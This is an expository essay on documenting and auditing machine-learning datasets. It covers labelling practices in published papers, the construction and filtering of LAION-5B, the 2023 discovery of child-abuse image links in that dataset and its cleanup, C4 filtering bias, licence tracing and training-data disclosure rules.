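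Keeping a benchmark's questions private protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. HLE's makers hold back a private set of questions, and a model that does much better on the public set has probably memorised some of it. The private questions went through the same filter as the public ones, so they probably contain a similar share of errors. The makers could let an independent group examine them under a confidentiality agreement, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

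The rewards also favour new material. HLE paid $5,000 for each of its 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. People who find errors can publish too, but usually by releasing a corrected dataset under a new name. This brings them citations but leaves the faulty original in circulation.

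## Asking where training data came from

A checker can judge a benchmark question by working out the answer, but the fault in training data may lie in how somebody gathered it, even if every label looks right. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that claimed its model could recognise criminals by their faces. The pictures of criminals were mugshots, while the others came from professional networking profiles. People smile for a profile picture but rarely for a mugshot, so critics argued that the model had learned to detect smiles instead. Testing it on more pictures from the same two sources would not have exposed the mistake, but a reader who knew the sources could have guessed it.

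### What researchers report about their labellers

Geiger and colleagues measured how often researchers report where their training data came from. They searched a bibliographic database for papers from 2013 to 2018 that used machine learning to classify things, and drew 200 at random from 25,883. The papers came from the physical, life and social sciences and the humanities, so many of the researchers were using machine learning as a tool for other work. At least four team members read each paper to answer up to 15 questions, then discussed their differences.

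Of the 200 papers, 141 presented a new classifier. Of those, 103 relied on labels from human judgement, although the team had to infer this in 40 cases. In 58 of the 103, the authors only reused labels that others had collected, and in the other 45 they collected at least some of their own.

| Question about the labelling | Papers with an answer (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Who did it? | 26 |
| What instructions did the labellers have? | 23 |
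| How many labellers were there? | 16 |
| What did they receive for the work? | 14 |
| Did several people label the same item? | 14 |
| How did the labellers train? | 7 |
| Where can a reader get the data? | 5 |

None of the 45 papers reported paying a labeller. Of the 14 that dealt with compensation, ten had their authors label the data, and four used volunteers. Only six papers reported that more than one person had labelled each item, and three of those reported how often the labellers agreed. A single label is risky even from an expert, since practising radiologists have an error rate of about 3 to 5 percent.

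Geiger had led a similar study of papers that used Twitter data, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019). About three quarters of the 74 papers with new labels identified the labellers, compared with 58 percent in the broader sample. Eleven of the 74 used crowd workers, and none of those reported the workers' pay. The Twitter papers may have identified labellers more often because many came from language research, which has long-standing customs for describing labels.

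These figures describe what authors wrote, and some authors may have done careful work without mentioning it. Geiger and colleagues give the example of geologists who follow a well-known classification scheme but don't say who applied it. With only 45 papers, the share that left out who did the labelling (42 percent) has a margin of error of about 14 points. But the readers were more thorough than most, and an ordinary reader would probably find less. Their first answers to a question were unanimous only about half of the time, usually because one of them had found a sentence that the others had missed.

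### Speech datasets with the same ancestor

Authors who reuse a dataset can refer readers to the paper that introduced it, but this helps only if that paper explains where the data came from. In a student project at Delft, Liem and colleagues applied the questions from Geiger's Twitter study to five papers from an audio and speech conference. The papers' references often led to other datasets instead of this information.

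One of the five describes a speech toolkit that its developers tested on about 30 datasets. Three of these came from a single collection, published in 1991, of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud. Half of another dataset, made from TED talks, was identical to its predecessor. Good results on all of them would look like several independent successes, but a model that handled American newsreading well would get credit for it three times. The datasets also varied enormously in range. One Japanese collection, for example, is ten hours of one woman's voice.

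Another of the papers is about separating the voices of people who talk at once. It uses recordings made by overlaying two or three of the *Wall Street Journal* readings, although recordings of real conversations exist. A model that separates the overlaid readings well might still struggle with people arguing at a dinner table.

Some of the training data came from other models. A dataset for detecting faked voices contains speech generated by 17 systems, and its documentation mentions WaveNet, a speech generator whose developers had also trained it on music. Tracing the fake voices to their source would require knowing what data each of the 17 systems was trained on. This problem will become more common as more training data comes from models.

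A student did most of the tracing alone, and Liem and colleagues describe their diagrams as initial information rather than a complete map. In one case the documents had gaps, but the dataset's creator, Keith Ito, answered questions promptly. Getting those answers, like reconstructing MNIST, depended on a particular person still being available.

### How LAION-5B came together

Hand labelling cannot supply billions of examples, so the makers of image generators turned to pictures that already had captions on the web. OpenAI and Google kept their collections private. LAION, a non-profit, built a public equivalent with sponsorship from Hugging Face and the image-generation company Stability AI. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues describe the dataset in *LAION-5B* (2022). It has 5.85 billion entries, each consisting of a link to an image, a caption and some measurements. About 2.3 billion of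 the captions are in English.

Unpaid developers wrote software that did the work in four steps:

1. It went through web pages saved by Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, and picked out images with alt-text, the description that screen-reading software reads to blind users.
2. It detected the language of each description.
3. It downloaded the images and dropped very small files and captions of fewer than five characters.
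4. It used CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to compare each image with its caption.

CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, **a**, and a text into another list, **b**. If the text describes the image well, the two lists point in similar directions, which the software measured as

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The project kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion images.

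The comparison tests only whether a caption fits its picture, so a stolen medical photograph passes if its caption is accurate. LAION used separate filters to remove illegal content, but it left in pornography and other offensive material so that researchers could study it. It scored each image on how likely it was to be sexual, and users could decide what to exclude.

### An award and 59 answers

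The dataset was useful. The smallest CLIP model that LAION's team trained on 400 million of its pairs scored 62.9 percent on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 63.3 percent for OpenAI's original. In November 2022, LAION-5B won one of the two outstanding paper prizes in the NeurIPS dataset track (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, 2022). The track accepted 163 papers that year, and according to NeurIPS (2022), its reviewers paid specific attention to documentation quality. The prize citation mentions the dataset's size and openness, the models its makers had reproduced, and their tools for searching the data and detecting unsuitable images.

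LAION had also documented the dataset in a datasheet with 59 questions. The answers state frankly that the data included sexually explicit, racist and abusive content, that nobody had notified the people in the pictures, and that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model into production using the dataset as it was. The datasheet also reports that a University of Washington office saw no need for an ethics board to review the work, partly because the data was public, and that the NeurIPS ethics review had found no serious issues.

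In 2021, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe had already examined LAION-400M, an earlier release, and found pornography and harmful stereotypes. Google used part of the same release to train Imagen, an image generator. According to Fortune (2023), Google decided in 2022 not to make Imagen public because an audit of the data had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The Imagen paper won a prize in the main track at the same conference. 404 Media reports that LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats that their software might be collecting images of child abuse.

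So the documentation requirement had worked, in that anyone who read the datasheet could learn that the collection was unsafe to use as it stood. But the warning didn't remove anything from the dataset, and users didn't have to follow it. Although LAION recommended academic use only, it released its list under a licence that allows commercial use. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) notes that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two popular commercial image generators, were both trained on parts of LAION-5B. The prize committee could easily see what the dataset had made possible, but finding out what was in it would have taken a separate research project.

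### Sampling and its limits

Viewing every image in LAION-5B, at one per second without sleeping, would take about 185 years. Some smaller collections have been viewed in full. Paullada and colleagues describe how the artist Everest Pipkin spent hundreds of hours watching an entire video dataset from MIT. Pipkin remarked that the curators of such collections may know them less well than the people paid to label them. For larger datasets, the simplest method is to examine a random sample.

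For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues drew 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, and had a program rate each one for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. They calculated the percentage of captions with a rating above a chosen threshold. Hateful captions made up as much as 0.7 percent of the larger dataset and 0.6 percent of the smaller one. The combined rate for all three kinds of language was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger dataset. Removing images with high scores for sexual content still left some hateful captions, because those scores depend only on the picture.

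With so many captions, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the program's ratings are questionable. It gave a hate rating of 0.90 to a caption claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many readers would call partisan rather than hateful. LAION had also lowered its similarity cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two releases, so the growth in size may not be the reason the captions got worse.

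Sampling is a poor way to find something very rare. If a share p of the entries is bad, a random sample of n entries misses all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The investigation that led to LAION-5B's withdrawal found 1,008 working links to illegal or probably illegal images, or about one in 5.8 million entries. A sample would need about 17 million images to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Viewing them for a second each would take more than 4,800 hours, and the viewer would be looking for images that are illegal to possess in many countries.

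### The 2023 discovery

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, found the links without looking at the images. He published the results in December 2023 as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). According to the Observatory's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers compared digital fingerprints of the images with lists kept by child protection organisations. A Canadian organisation confirmed matches where it could. The sources included pornography sites and mainstream social media.

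LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets on the day the report appeared. It pointed out that it distributed only links and had used filters against such material. The following August, it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian organisations and a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead by then. It also removed links to pictures that, according to Human Rights Watch, might reveal private information about children.

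LAION could do this without visiting the links because it already had a fingerprint of every image. It had computed the fingerprints in early 2023 for another purpose, to stop attackers from replacing the picture at a listed address with a harmful one. Having them was partly luck, but also good record-keeping, and a Croissant file's checksums now provide the same kind of record.

LAION's upper limit of 2,236 links covers only material that its partners knew of. Their lists miss new images, and can miss resized copies because resizing changes an image's exact fingerprint. LAION still concludes that filters alone are not reliable enough, and recommends that anyone who collects images from the web use lists of known material.

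LAION had already scored the overwhelming majority of the matches above 0.99 for sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it had removed everything with such a score in 2022, it would have removed most of the illegal links, along with some material that researchers might have wanted to study. For the main cleaned version, LAION removed images that scored above 0.95 if their captions also contained suspicious words. This removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1 percent of the dataset.

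LAION complained that it had learned of the report from a journalist one day before publication, though Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers usually tell the people responsible first so that they can fix a fault before criminals hear of it. The complaint seems fair, since copies of the list were still online when the news came out. But Stanford had reported the addresses to child protection organisations, which could get the images themselves taken down.

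### Copies, derivatives and trained models

Copies of LAION-5B survived its withdrawal, as copies of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb had survived theirs. LAION devised a way for people to clean old copies by comparing their list with the new one and deleting every entry missing from the new list. Tens of millions of entries are missing, most of them harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones linked to illegal images. But each owner has to choose to do this, and LAION can't tell who has.

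Models are harder to correct than datasets, because deleting an entry from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The Stanford report recommended retiring models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway had removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face by the time the cleaned dataset appeared, eight months after the report. Removing the model from the site did not recall existing copies.

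Renaming a dataset can also obscure which data a model was trained on. Hugging Face's page for part of the cleaned dataset lists models "trained or fine-tuned" on it, including three whose files date from October 2023, ten months before the cleaned dataset existed. The site probably carried the connection over from the old version, but a reader could easily conclude that these models were trained on the cleaned data.

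Withdrawing one dataset may achieve little if others contain the same material. DataComp CommonPool, a later collection of 12.8 billion pairs from the same web archive, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool, and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images showed people's CVs. By the time of their audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

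CommonPool's makers tried to protect privacy by blurring faces with software. Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed at least 100 million faces. This is consistent with the makers' own tests, in which it found only 90.5 percent of faces. At that rate, it would miss 95 million faces in a billion. Users can also switch the blurring off.

The makers of both datasets largely left it to individuals to find their own data and ask for its removal. When someone discovered their medical records through LAION-5B, a member of the project replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Removing a picture from its website breaks the link for future users but doesn't affect copies already downloaded. Most people also have no reason to check whether their data is included.

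### Counting sources and tracing licences

Text collections raise the same questions, and two further methods help to answer them. One is to count how much of the text came from each source. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) did this for C4, a collection of about 156 billion words and word fragments that Google filtered from Common Crawl to train language models. Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website. Some of those patents were machine translations, so models trained on C4 learned partly from the output of other models. About half of the pages were hosted in the United States.

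They also examined what was removed by Google's filter, which discarded any page containing a word from a list of banned words, most of them sexual or obscene. The filter removed 42 percent of the documents most likely to be in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent of those in White American English. It also removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people. Nobody could have learned this from C4 alone, since it contains only the pages that the filter kept.

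The team also put C4 into a searchable index so that anyone could check whether it contained a particular website or phrase. LAION had offered a similar tool for images. With an index, users can find a single entry among billions, which they can't do by sampling, but they have to know what to search for. Hong and colleagues add that strangers can use an index of people's pictures to gather information about those people.

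The other method is to trace licences back to their origin. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, did this in a survey of text datasets, which is also the source of Longjohn and colleagues' figure for missing licences. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues reported in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) that when popular hosting sites did list a licence, it was wrong more than half the time. Some errors made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended, so a company that relied on the hosting site could break a licence without knowing it.

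Permission can also change after collection. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the same initiative examined 14,000 websites used in common training collections. Within a year, owners had used robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may copy, to close off about 5 percent of all the text in C4 and 28 percent of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. CommonPool's web archives date from 2014 to 2022, before most of these changes, and the software for downloading its images doesn't check a website's current robots.txt file.

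### Open collections and undisclosed ones

Developers can avoid many of these problems by choosing their sources differently. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it out of copyright or openly licensed. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as the versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 that were the same size and had used a similar amount of computing. This shows that a documented and licensed collection can produce a competent model, though not that it could produce a leading one, since the Llama models came out in 2023 and developers now use far more text.

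The leading developers publish much less. Birhane and colleagues complain that the papers introducing several of Google's image models left out critical details of the training data. After the Stanford report, OpenAI told reporters that it did not use LAION's data. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check it or test OpenAI's own data the way Thiel tested LAION's.

Developers have several reasons for not disclosing their training data. One is competition, which OpenAI cited along with safety in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, and a detailed list of sources would save their rivals some of that expense. Another is legal risk, because a copyright holder who finds their work on the list may sue. Privacy is a third, since publishing a collection that contains personal information spreads that information further. CommonPool's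 makers published the position of each detected face to help users blur it, which also made faces easier to extract.

The legal argument is the least attractive of these, because it amounts to a case for keeping people with valid claims from finding out about them. Schuhmann and colleagues answer the competitive argument by pointing out that it leaves only a few companies able to study how training data affects the largest models. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the data itself, but a weaker reason to withhold counts of sources, descriptions of filters or the results of an outside inspection.

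LAION's experience has probably made developers more cautious about publishing data. Because LAION published its data, it was blamed for a fault that private datasets collected from the same web may share, even though it had won a prize from NeurIPS. Rewards for openness would have to outweigh the risk of such blame.

As a compromise, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but not a list of individual works. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Under the European Commission's template, they must name the main public datasets they used, describe their other sources in general terms, and explain how they removed illegal content. For text and images collected from the web, they must list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the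 amount of content taken, though small companies can provide a shorter list.

A newspaper could learn from such a summary whether a developer had taken a lot of its articles, and anyone could see which models had used a dataset that later proved faulty. The summary would not have revealed the illegal links in LAION-5B, some of which led to well-known social media sites that would look unremarkable on any list. Finding those links required comparing fingerprints. A developer could run the same comparison on a private collection and publish the date, the lists it used and the number of matches, without giving competitors anything useful.
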